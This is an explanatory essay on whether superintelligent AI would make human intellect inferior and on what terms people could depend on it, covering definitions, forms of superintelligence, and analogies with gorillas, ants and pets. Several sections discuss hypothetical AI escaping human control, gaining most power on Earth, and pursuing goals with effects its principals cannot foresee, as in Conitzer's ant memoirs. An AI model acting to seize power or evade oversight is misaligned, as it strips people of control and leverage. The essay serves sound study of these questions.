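# Would superintelligent AI make human intellect inferior, and on what terms could people depend on it?

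## What the question asks

Superintelligence is the usual name for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea is older than the electronic computer. Writers have long asked what would happen to people if machines became more intelligent than them, and their answers range from catastrophe to a comfortable life much like a household pet's.

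### Superintelligence and lesser kinds of AI

A system can be superhuman without being superintelligent. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) doesn't count either as a superintelligence because each excels in only one domain. Researchers call such systems narrow AI. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* excludes chess programs for the same reason, since Bostrom's definition requires a system to surpass people in "virtually all domains".

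Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), falls between narrow AI and superintelligence. Meta and OpenAI have declared it their objective, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* sets the threshold for AGI at roughly the level of the median human. Current models already beat people at many tasks and trail them at others, so the first system general enough to count as AGI would be well above human level in much of what it did, rather than matching the median person task by task. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this kind of profile "jagged".

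In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject "human level" as a measure of AI. They question whether human intelligence is general, and would instead judge a system by whether it can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Their objection applies more to "human level" than to "superintelligence", which requires only comparing machines with people domain by domain.

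One can reasonably doubt that such comparisons add up to a single verdict of "more intelligent." In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) grants that intelligence has many dimensions, but replies that the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. This reply works when one side is better at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would be by definition. But if each side is better at some things, neither can be ranked above the other until someone decides which abilities matter more.

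Definitions of superintelligence also differ in whom the machine must beat, and at how much. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short text that shares its title with the later book, set the bar at the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". The book has "humans" and "virtually all". The difference is small on the page and large for the present subject. AI would outclass people across the board only if it surpassed them on every cognitive ability, whereas an intellect could satisfy the definition of 2014 and still trail people at something. (The definition is also silent on how the superiority comes about; Bostrom's book allows for a mind that thinks faster, a system of many minds working together, and a mind that thinks better at the same speed.)

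### Three meanings of "inferior"

The claim that superintelligence would make human intellect inferior can mean that people would perform worse, that they would be unable to understand what the machine understands, or that they would count for less. Performing worse does not entail either of the others. Someone who loses to a chess engine they own may still understand why its moves work, and does not count for less than the engine.

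A club player has a chess engine on her laptop that beats her every time and would beat the world champion too. She is completely inferior to it in performance, but she understands what it does. She knows the rules and the aim, recognises checkmate, and with the engine's analysis can usually find the move that lost her the game and see why. The engine examines far more positions than she can and evaluates them more accurately, but losing to it doesn't show that the game contains an idea she can't understand. Some of its moves may baffle even grandmasters, but that would have to be learned by studying the moves, because the score alone couldn't show it.

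The owner of a chess engine that outplays her still decides whether it runs, and her interests matter as much as they did before she installed it. Chess players already accept that skill doesn't change how much a person's interests count. A grandmaster has no stronger claim to a hospital bed than a beginner does.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, was an owner of this sort. When the journalist Anthony Liversidge visited him for *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), he found a large collection of chess machines. Shannon had discovered a shop in Los Angeles that sold them and bought one of each. He had once given Mikhail Botvinnik, several times world champion, a close game in Moscow, but by 1987 he no longer played. When Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him, Shannon answered that he was "rooting for machines".

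The chess engine counterexample shows only that the entailment fails. The engine is superhuman only at chess, and its owner stays in control because she is better at everything else, including deciding when to turn it off. If a system were also better at strategy, persuasion and engineering, people's worse performance could lead them to lose control, and they might then count for less in practice, whatever their moral standing. That link would be causal, so anyone who asserts it has to argue for it from facts about the systems and the circumstances, not from the definition of superintelligence.

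As early as 1951, Alan Turing separated the humiliation of being outperformed by machines from the danger of losing control of them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he imagined that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but held that the species would still "feel greatly humbled".

### Dependence, leverage, alignment and mutualism

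Dependence means needing another party for something one cannot supply oneself or replace. It can run one way or both ways, and the direction affects each side's bargaining power. A town that draws all its water from one landowner's spring depends on the landowner. If the town is also the only buyer within reach, the landowner depends on the town too, and each side has something to withhold in a dispute over the price. If the landowner then lays a pipe to a distant city, the town still needs the water as much as before, but the landowner no longer depends on the town.

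The town has lost leverage, which is one party's ability to withhold something from another, or to harm it, if the two fail to agree. These are separate sources of leverage. The townspeople can no longer threaten to stop buying, though they might still dig up the pipe. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies the same division to people and AI. Human leverage over an AI comes from its dependence on what people supply, such as labour and chips, and from the damage people could do to its output if cooperation broke down.

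Alignment here means the degree to which an AI system's goals give weight to human interests. Mohseni treats it as a number between 0 and 1. At 0, an AI lets people have resources only in exchange for what they provide. Above 0, it also does so because human welfare is one of its goals. Mohseni uses the word "goals" to summarise what a system reliably does, without making any claim about its inner life.

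Mutualism is a term from biology for a relationship that leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other. For people, Mohseni takes "without each other" to mean their situation before AI. A mutualism can be very unequal, and it doesn't require goodwill. The town and the landowner had one while each needed the other, and neither had to like the other. Mohseni calls this kind an exchange mutualism, which would last even if the AI gave human interests no weight. A care mutualism lasts only because the AI gives them weight.

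### Butler, Good and Shannon

The hope that machines will be good to people because they need people goes back at least to June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed Cellarius. Butler proposed that machines were evolving, selected by their usefulness to man rather than by natural selection, and that people were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he wrote. He meant inferior in power and self-control, not in arithmetic, and he expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

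Butler expected this to be tolerable, even an improvement on man's "present wild state", because machines would depend on people to feed and repair them, build their young and dispose of their dead. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. Likewise, if mankind died out, the machines would be as badly off or worse. Since each side needed the other, he thought it reasonable to suppose that the machines would be kind.

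The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people also eat the sheep that they depend on and, in Butler's judgement, treat kindly on the whole. Butler answers that machines cannot eat us, but having no appetite for people would not give them a motive to be kind. He also expected machines to depend completely on man only until they could reproduce, and he observed that people already used machinery to make machinery and had every interest in taking this further. The letter then reverses itself and calls for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, since a page earlier he jokes about the "fertile union between two steam engines".

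Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao nonetheless take his conjecture seriously in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which introduces an evolutionary model with his sentence about kindness. It concludes that even if a line of AI systems relies on human resources, being useful to people may give it no advantage over its competitors. That reliance favours helpful systems only if people direct their support to the systems that help them, and only while the systems still need that support.

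A century after Butler, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) reversed the dependence, so that people needed the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. In a passage that later writers repeat, and that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

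That argument depends heavily on the word "all". A machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not start an explosion, and the definition excludes such a machine. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust it before they could control it. Bostrom repeated the idea of the last invention in 2009 without the word "docile", but he also left open whether the result would be good or bad, and suggested that it might depend on how people designed the first such system.

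Shannon supplied the image that most people now remember. When Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to the capability of machines and could visualise a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Others have since given the remark meanings that he did not. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents it in the headline as a warning about superintelligent AI and in the article as a picture of mutual love and loyalty. The question about friendship supports the gentler reading, as does his doubt that machines "would take over", recorded in Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*. But Shannon gave no reason why robots should treat people as well as a fond owner treats a dog, though Butler, who also compared people to dogs, had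 offered an argument.

### Two questions

Could AI systems surpass human thinking in every respect, including in what people are able to understand? What kind of relationship could people have with far more capable systems, and could it stay good for people?

If superintelligent AI did make human intellect inferior, that would not settle the terms on which people could depend on it, because how people fare depends on more than who thinks better. In Mohseni's model, even when an AI gives no weight to human interests, there may be a division of resources that leaves both sides better off than they would be alone. Whether one exists depends on how much of its productivity the AI would keep without human support, compared with the share of resources that people need. The AI's capability is not part of this condition.

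Mohseni links capability to dependence by assuming that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, and the losses people can impose shrink relative to what it produces. He says he has not derived this. The assumption is plausible, which is why the question about ability deserves an answer first. But it could fail if new tasks for people keep appearing, because AI may then continue to depend on them. An AI that did outgrow its need for people might still be aligned with them. People could also lose their leverage to systems well short of superintelligence if those systems did human work adequately and cheaply enough, as the pipe did in the landowner example.

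## Speed, number and quality as ways to exceed a human mind

Bostrom's book defines three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

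In *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace compares speed, number and quality to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. She doubts that number belongs on the list, because adding minds seems to be a means of getting faster or better results rather than a separate way of being intelligent.

### Speed

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would get through a year of thought in 8.76 hours and a forty-year career in just over two weeks.

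Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, meaning a computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage, in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is sound, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds at the first speed and a millennium of work would take 8.76 hours at the second. The passage also says that the emulation at 10,000 times human speed would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, which is too long. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

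The rest of the world does not speed up with the mind. At 1,000 times human speed, a drug trial with two years of follow-up would feel like a wait of 2,000 years. Communication would also feel slow, since light needs at least 0.067 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which is eighteen and a half hours to a mind running at a million times human speed. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds to prefer digital work and to settle close to one another. How much they could achieve depends on what limits progress. Bostrom suggested in 2009 that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. A fast mind would transform fields where that is true, but it would spend most of its time waiting in fields limited by the pace of experiments.

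### Number

Suppose 10,000 copies of one human-level mind run at human speed. If a project divides into independent parts, they can do 10,000 years of work on it in a year, but few projects divide so neatly. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N copies split the rest equally, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one copy. With 5 per cent of the work in sequence, 10,000 copies finish about 20 times as fast, and a million copies are hardly faster. One mind at 10,000 times human speed would finish 10,000 times as fast, because it also does the sequential part faster. Grace concludes that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, at least as well.

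The copies might not count as a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition requires a system to vastly outperform every existing organisation, and many companies already employ 10,000 people. His example is a planet with a million times the Earth's population. If one scientist of Newton's calibre arises for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

Sharing what each copy learns matters more than the number of copies. If 10,000 copies each spent a week reading different books, and all of them then knew what each had read, each would gain about 190 years of reading in that week. A human colleague who has read a book can only tell others about it. But merging what the copies have learned is harder than copying a finished mind, and a system that allows copying may not allow merging. Copies also begin with the same blind spots, so if the original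 reliably makes a mistake, all 10,000 will make it and a vote among them won't catch it. The one advantage Grace could think of that groups have over a single fast thinker is their variety of knowledge and approach, which identical copies start without.

The history of science gives some reason to doubt that more minds bring proportionally more discoveries. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reports a tally from four lists of significant advances, in which the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. He blames organisation, since scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others produce. A graphene researcher replies that the easy discoveries have already been made. His own first experiment on the material was simple, and the next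 two were each harder than the last. The tally was unpublished, so it is weak evidence, but the disagreement matters for AI because sharing everything would largely free AI copies from the problem of organisation, while they would still run out of easy discoveries, and sooner than people do.

### Quality

One person can think better than another without thinking faster. For example, two people who think equally fast might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One adds them in order, which takes 99 additions. The other notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that there are fifty such pairs, so the total is 50 times 101, or 5,050.

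Someone who kept adding in order could make up for the worse method by working faster, but how much faster depends on the length of the list. Pairing takes about three steps however long the list is (add one to the last number, multiply by the last number, halve the result). To keep up, the person adding in order has to be 33 times as fast on a list of 100 numbers and more than 300,000 times as fast on a list of a million. No fixed advantage in speed compensates for a worse method on problems of every size.

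Over a limited range, though, speed can substitute for quality. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, say that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, so version 14 could roughly match it given at least six times as long. A fast mind also has time to look for better methods, and would probably have noticed the pairs after a thousand years of adding in order.

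In principle the substitution has no limit, because a person with endless time and paper could carry out, step by step, any program that a computer can run, including a quality superintelligence. This is hopeless in practice because, at one step a second, she would need 63 years to reproduce one second of work by a processor that performs two billion steps a second.

Bostrom thinks quality would be, in some vague sense, the most capable form. He has in mind problems whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can solve them piece by piece, and he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have written what Proust wrote alone. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are otherwise mostly normal. Their condition suggests that some talents need specialised circuitry as well as general brain power, so there may be useful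 talents for which no human has the circuitry. That is a reasonable guess, but the fact that some people lack a talent others have does not show that there are valuable talents everyone lacks, let alone that these would make it possible to grasp ideas people cannot.

Bostrom expects that any one of the forms could develop the technology for the others, so the differences between them may fade with time.

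### Why the human brain is unlikely to be the ceiling

The argument that much better minds are possible starts from the premises that human thought depends on the brain, even when people work in groups and use technology, and that the brain is a physical organ with narrow limits. Carlsmith describes a brain with about 100 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 connections among them, which runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the writer Scott Alexander guesses that human brains stopped evolving to be larger because bigger heads would not fit through the birth canal.

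Machines have limits too, but not these. Carlsmith takes the figures for machines in the following comparison from Bostrom's book.

| | Human brain | Computer hardware | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation | A few hundred firings per second at most | 2 billion cycles per second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | A few hundred metres per second at most | 300 million metres per second, with optical links | 1 million |
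| Size | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse | None fixed |

These ratios don't estimate how much faster a machine would think, because a neuron's firing and a processor's cycle do different amounts of work, and the brain has billions of neurons active in parallel. But the firing rate does imply, as Bostrom notes, that anything the brain does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred consecutive steps. The skull and the energy supply would limit a brain's growth long before signal speed did. Bostrom calculates that signals could cross a brain of 0.11 cubic metres, about eighty times the volume of a human brain, and return within ten milliseconds.

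The last premise is that cognitive ability varies widely among people and among species. It evidently depends on features of the brain that can differ, and there is no obvious reason why the best human should have the best possible set of them. Size cannot be the only feature that matters, because sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours. This premise gives the weakest support, because every mind in the comparison is at or below the level of the best human, so it doesn't show how far ability could rise with a better design. Carlsmith also points to machines that already beat people at calculation and at games, which is some direct evidence from above the human level, but each of those successes is narrow.

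Together, the premises make it very likely that minds better than ours are possible. Evolution was limited to brains that run on 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, so it would be a strange coincidence if it had produced the best mind that physics allows. The premises don't establish how much better a mind could be.

### How much room there is above the best human

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, thinks there is an enormous amount of room above human intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model* he describes a diagram he used in lectures. A line runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to the "village idiot" and Einstein, then continues far to the right. He places the two men almost together, near the left-hand end, because their brains have nearly the same design, with the same prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. When he showed the diagram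 at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky fills the right-hand side with planet-sized computers and other minds from science fiction, and he admits that fiction is not evidence.

Alexander puts numbers on the same idea. On his first, deliberately naive scale, the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200, so a computer that gained two points a year would need seventy years to get from one to the other. He argues that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, whereas producing Einstein took only random variation in an existing design. That suggests scores of 90 and 100, and the same computer would need only five years. Both sets of numbers are invented, so the example shows how much the estimated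 time depends on the scale but can't establish which scale is correct.

Magnus Vinding's essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* mainly disputes the comparison between people and chimpanzees, but it also uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. On the Elo scale, the standard measure of strength in chess, a beginner rates about 300. The highest rating any person has achieved, according to Vinding, is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates put the best possible player near 3600. Carlsen is therefore about 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below the best possible player.

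Only differences between Elo ratings predict results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. At a gap of 700 this is 0.0175, or 1.75 points from a hundred games, which might be three or four draws and no wins. For the exact gap of 718 between Carlsen and the best possible player, the formula gives 1.58 per cent, close to Vinding's figure of about 1.5 per cent, so Carlsen could expect one point from every 63 games. The beginner would need nearly three million games against Carlsen to expect one point.

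Engines now have ratings well above 3600, but these do not by themselves refute the estimated ceiling, because the zero point of an engine rating list is arbitrary unless the engines also play people. Pohl (2026), who tests engines against one another, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905, but he calls his unit Celo, for computer Elo, and warns that "there are no human or 'realistic' Elo numbers" in engine chess. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The two lists cover different chess variants, both with altered starting positions.

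Comparisons within one rating list are more informative. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 19 scores 63 per cent against Stockfish 16, which dates from June 2023. Stockfish's developers claim that version 19 gains up to 44 rating points over version 18, and Pohl measures a gain of 30. Engines are still improving, and nobody has shown how far they are from perfect play.

The rules of chess also limit how far a better player can pull ahead in rating. Pohl starts his games from openings chosen to reduce draws, but 63 per cent of the 27,000 games are still drawn, and Black wins only 40 games. If a position is a draw with best play, an opponent who makes no serious mistake will draw against any player, however intelligent. Designing a drug or planning a campaign has no equivalent of the forced draw, so the 700 points are little guide to the room for improvement in those tasks.

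The lower part of Vinding's range has a different problem, because it mixes ability with practice. Most beginners can gain many hundreds of points by studying, without any change in the design of their brains. Yudkowsky's scale and Vinding's could both be right, since Yudkowsky's compares designs and Vinding's compares results, and people with very similar brains can play chess at very different levels. But the chess figures do refute the inference from similar brains to similar performance. The range of human performance that a machine has to climb through can therefore be long. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion, and by the end they had about a million times more computing power. The climb was quicker in Go. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone head start to beat an eleven-year-old, and AlphaGo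 defeated Lee Sedol nineteen years later.

### Better equipped or more intelligent?

Some critics of the term "superintelligence" argue that an AI with faster hardware, a larger memory and thousands of copies would be better equipped than people but not more intelligent, because it would perform the mental operations that people already perform. In the same way, a crane can lift more than a person can, but it does nothing other than lift.

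This is a fair description of speed and number. Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, but faster. The description doesn't cover quality, because the person who paired the numbers had no better equipment than the person who added them in order. One version of the objection tries to account for quality too, by claiming that intelligence consists of exactly eight ways of resolving conflicts between demands and resources, and that no amount of hardware can add a ninth. It is hard to establish that there are exactly eight, and even if there were, a system could use them better than people do and so think better at the same speed.

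Equipment and intelligence are also hard to separate, because extra equipment such as memory would change what a mind could think of. Human working memory holds only four or five items at a time. A mind that could hold fifty might see at once how the parts of a problem fit together, while a person has to work through them with pencil and paper.

The AI researcher Joar Skalse suggests that much of humans' lead over other animals may come from language, which lets people accumulate knowledge over generations. That lead is the usual reason for expecting a vast range of possible intelligence. Skalse cites reports that children who grew up among animals did not seem obviously better than animals at solving problems. If language was a leap that can happen only once, people might be just one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and AI might produce geniuses but nothing godlike. He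 offers this as speculation. The evidence from the children is poor, because neglect may have damaged them. Innate ability also seems to matter, because no amount of teaching gives an ape the abilities it gives a child.

Even if Skalse is right about intelligence, AI could still become far more powerful than people. If humans came to dominate because they could pass on knowledge, software has a stronger form of the same advantage, since it can copy itself along with everything it has learned. Skalse accepts this, and thinks that in every plausible scenario unchecked AI systems, even ones equivalent to human minds, would end up with most of the power on Earth.

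Skalse thinks the difference between number and quality matters for control. If an AI system's power comes from 10,000 copies of a roughly human mind, people can keep the copies apart, inspect each one's work and limit the hardware they run on. People cannot divide a single mind of much higher quality into parts they can check. One reply is that a group collectively far smarter than people is as hard to supervise as one very intelligent mind. That is plausible if the copies communicate freely, so the advantage Skalse describes would last only as long as people could keep them apart.

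## What comparisons with ants, apes and pets show

Nobody has lived alongside a species more intelligent than our own. Writers who want to picture it usually start with the relationship between people and a less intelligent animal, then put AI in the place of the people and people in the place of the animal. A lot depends on which animal they pick, because gorillas, ants and spaniels are all less intelligent than people but fare very differently.

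### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, compares people facing superintelligent AI to gorillas facing people. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reprints, he recalls that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. He says gorillas now have no future beyond what people "deign to allow". He uses "gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described the same problem as how to keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually be more powerful than people.

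Gorillas are much stronger than people and still have no say in their own future, so physical strength can't decide it. People cleared the gorillas' forests for farmland and timber, so the comparison doesn't depend on people hating gorillas. Mountain gorillas were down to several hundred by the 1980s and have since recovered to more than a thousand. They behaved much the same throughout, and recovered largely because other people pay for rangers and vets to protect them.

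Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees to argue more generally that a large gap in cognitive ability brings a large gap in the power to shape the world. The AI researcher François Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural abilities. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answers that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He also compares people from different eras. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody then knew. He thinks the gap between a chimpanzee and a human is similar but much larger.

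One problem with this argument is that it rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, looks for other cases and finds none. It points out that chimpanzees share their forests with leopards, which are less intelligent and fairly often kill them. If the smarter animal reliably won, we would expect the smartest animal in each region to control it, but before humans none did.

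A commenter on the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their most useful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any rise in innate intelligence. The comparison with chimpanzees goes too far, since hunter-gatherers with fire and spears had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. But if *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and agriculture about 12,000, as another commenter says, people went without farming for 94 per cent of their history.

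Vinding's essay develops Skalse's suspicion that language was a leap that can happen only once. Vinding argues that modern people have two things chimpanzees lack entirely: symbolic language, which made science possible, and technology that each generation improves on. Physics went from nothing to predicting the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could predict them only slightly more accurately. Similarly, a better mind could refine the theory of evolution but not discover it again. Vinding concludes that AI could improve on what people have without ever surpassing people in the way that people surpass chimpanzees.

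The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, makes a related argument that future machines won't be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Once a mind can think abstractly, Hanson argues, its understanding of other minds depends mainly on how much it knows about minds in general, and people already know a good deal.

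Both objections are right that people have crossed a line that chimpanzees and goldfish have not, but two parties can both be across that line and still be very unequal. In 1898 an invading British and Egyptian army fought a Sudanese army at Omdurman. Both sides had writing and technology built up over many generations, and their soldiers had the same kind of brain, but the invaders had far better guns. About fifty of the invaders and more than ten thousand Sudanese died.

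The air conditioner example illustrates the corresponding point about comprehension. A householder in 1517 had language and abstract thought but couldn't have judged the plan in advance. Unlike a chimpanzee, though, she could probably have learned the missing physics from a good teacher, so the example doesn't show that anything would remain permanently beyond people. General knowledge is also less useful than Vinding suggests. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says he could use mathematics to describe the limits on a computer made from an entire solar system. Naam could do that and still not know what the computer was about to do.

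Speed and copying could give AI this kind of advantage, which is large but falls short of a new step from zero to one. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes within a few such days. Another notes that the more intelligent side doesn't always win. If two drivers head straight at each other, a stupid driver who has visibly made himself unable to swerve beats a clever one who still can. But that tactic requires a car, and gorillas have no equivalent, so they have no leverage in the sense used earlier.

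### Ants

Writers who want to suggest the widest gap between superintelligent AI and people usually compare people to ants. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, complained that this comparison implies a terrible failure of the sciences of mind, because human minds would be unable to grasp the most important concepts. He believed that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important, though he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

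In a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that lice and cockroaches have thrived around people without knowing what a person is. He inferred that people might likewise predict some of what a far superior mind would do. They might, but those predictions could still fail to protect them, just as avoiding large animals does not protect a butterfly from insecticide.

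The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses ants to ask whether people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligent AI that would do whatever they told it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants somehow got the chance to align humans, so that humans do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts. He assumes that the method works and that the ants stay as they are. He then writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans whom the ants have aligned in different ways. In most of the memoirs, a disease threatens the colonies.

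Ants deal with food, predators and obstacles, so they would obviously ask humans for help with those. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, and never study anything else. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know why and go on serving the survivors as before. In another memoir, the humans may do science in their spare time but their duties stay the same, so they identify a fungus and do nothing about it. Humans who may only pass on information can tell the ants where to find food, but cannot explain infection to them. Humans who may act on their theories, but only in ways ants would recognise, lead infected ants away from the colony. That is not enough to stop the fungus, and they cannot use an antifungal because ants could not recognise that action.

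Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In one memoir, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters and may pursue it however they like. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals right beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants could not have ruled this out because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the well-known story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, a disaster that people can at least imagine beforehand.

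In another memoir, the ants put only a few things off limits, above all the structure and location of the ant hill. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. The ants never leave Earth, because moving an ant hill into space would violate the concept of an ant hill.

The ants could instead let humans work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, since an ant that could understand the offer would have to be a different creature. If the Council fell back on maximising the ants' pleasure, it would be applying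 its own view of what is good for ants. Either way, the ants would no longer have the control that aligning the humans was meant to secure.

Conitzer grants that real ants could never have aligned anyone, and that people created AI, whereas humans and ants both evolved. He says neither fact matters for his question, which is what success would look like. A more serious difference is that people can ask for a result without knowing how to get it. Patients ask doctors to cure illnesses they don't know how to treat, which is a kind of request no ant can make. The householder of 1517 could have asked for a cool house and felt whether she had one. But she couldn't have asked what the refrigerant would do if it leaked, and common refrigerants damaged the ozone layer for much of the twentieth century. So the argument applies to people in a weaker form. They can specify and check results they would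 recognise, but they are exposed to harm when a plan has effects they have no concept of.

How exposed people are depends on how far above them the AI is. Conitzer considers a milder superintelligence that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. With a lot of effort and help, people could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that AI would stop there.

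Grace (2023) thinks ants could provide services worth buying, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks and chasing other insects off crops. She calculates that a million ants eat about two kilograms a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. Her argument challenges a common reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people rather than kill them. The reply is that people don't trade with ants, which assumes that ants have nothing worth buying.

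For that price, the ants might clean a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, so Grace estimates that a colony can move 70 grams a day, which is more than she guesses the crumbs on the floor would weigh. These figures are very rough, but if anything 70 grams is too low, because a colony that eats two kilograms a day must be able to carry far more.

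According to Grace, people don't hire ants because nobody can tell an ant what the job is or that payment will follow. An ant may also lack the memory to keep an agreement made five minutes ago. AI systems can talk to people, so communication would not be the same obstacle. The two sides would not need to share every concept to make a deal. Grace says that telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot. Macaques at a temple in Bali trade with even less communication, snatching visitors' belongings and returning them in exchange for food.

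The ants would do poorly out of that bargain. By leaving a kitchen to save their lives, they would lose the kitchen and escape only a danger that the householder had created. If they were given a plate of honey for leaving, they could be better off than if the householder had never existed, and the arrangement would be a mutualism. Grace also concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people do, and that people would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to people. Her argument shows that the ants are not evidence that trade must fail, but it does not show that people would always have something to sell.

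### Pets and livestock

Butler and Shannon both compared people to dogs. The comparison is attractive because many dogs live well, but an animal's prospects can depend on whether people keep it for affection or for use. An owner who loves an old dog will pay a vet to keep it comfortable long after it has stopped being useful. A dairy cow may have good food and good health, but the farmer will usually send her to slaughter at five or six, when her yield or fertility drops, although she could live to about twenty. Most working horses were likewise no longer kept once engines did the work more cheaply. Affection is the safer basis for dependence, though animal shelters hold many dogs whose owners stopped caring about them.

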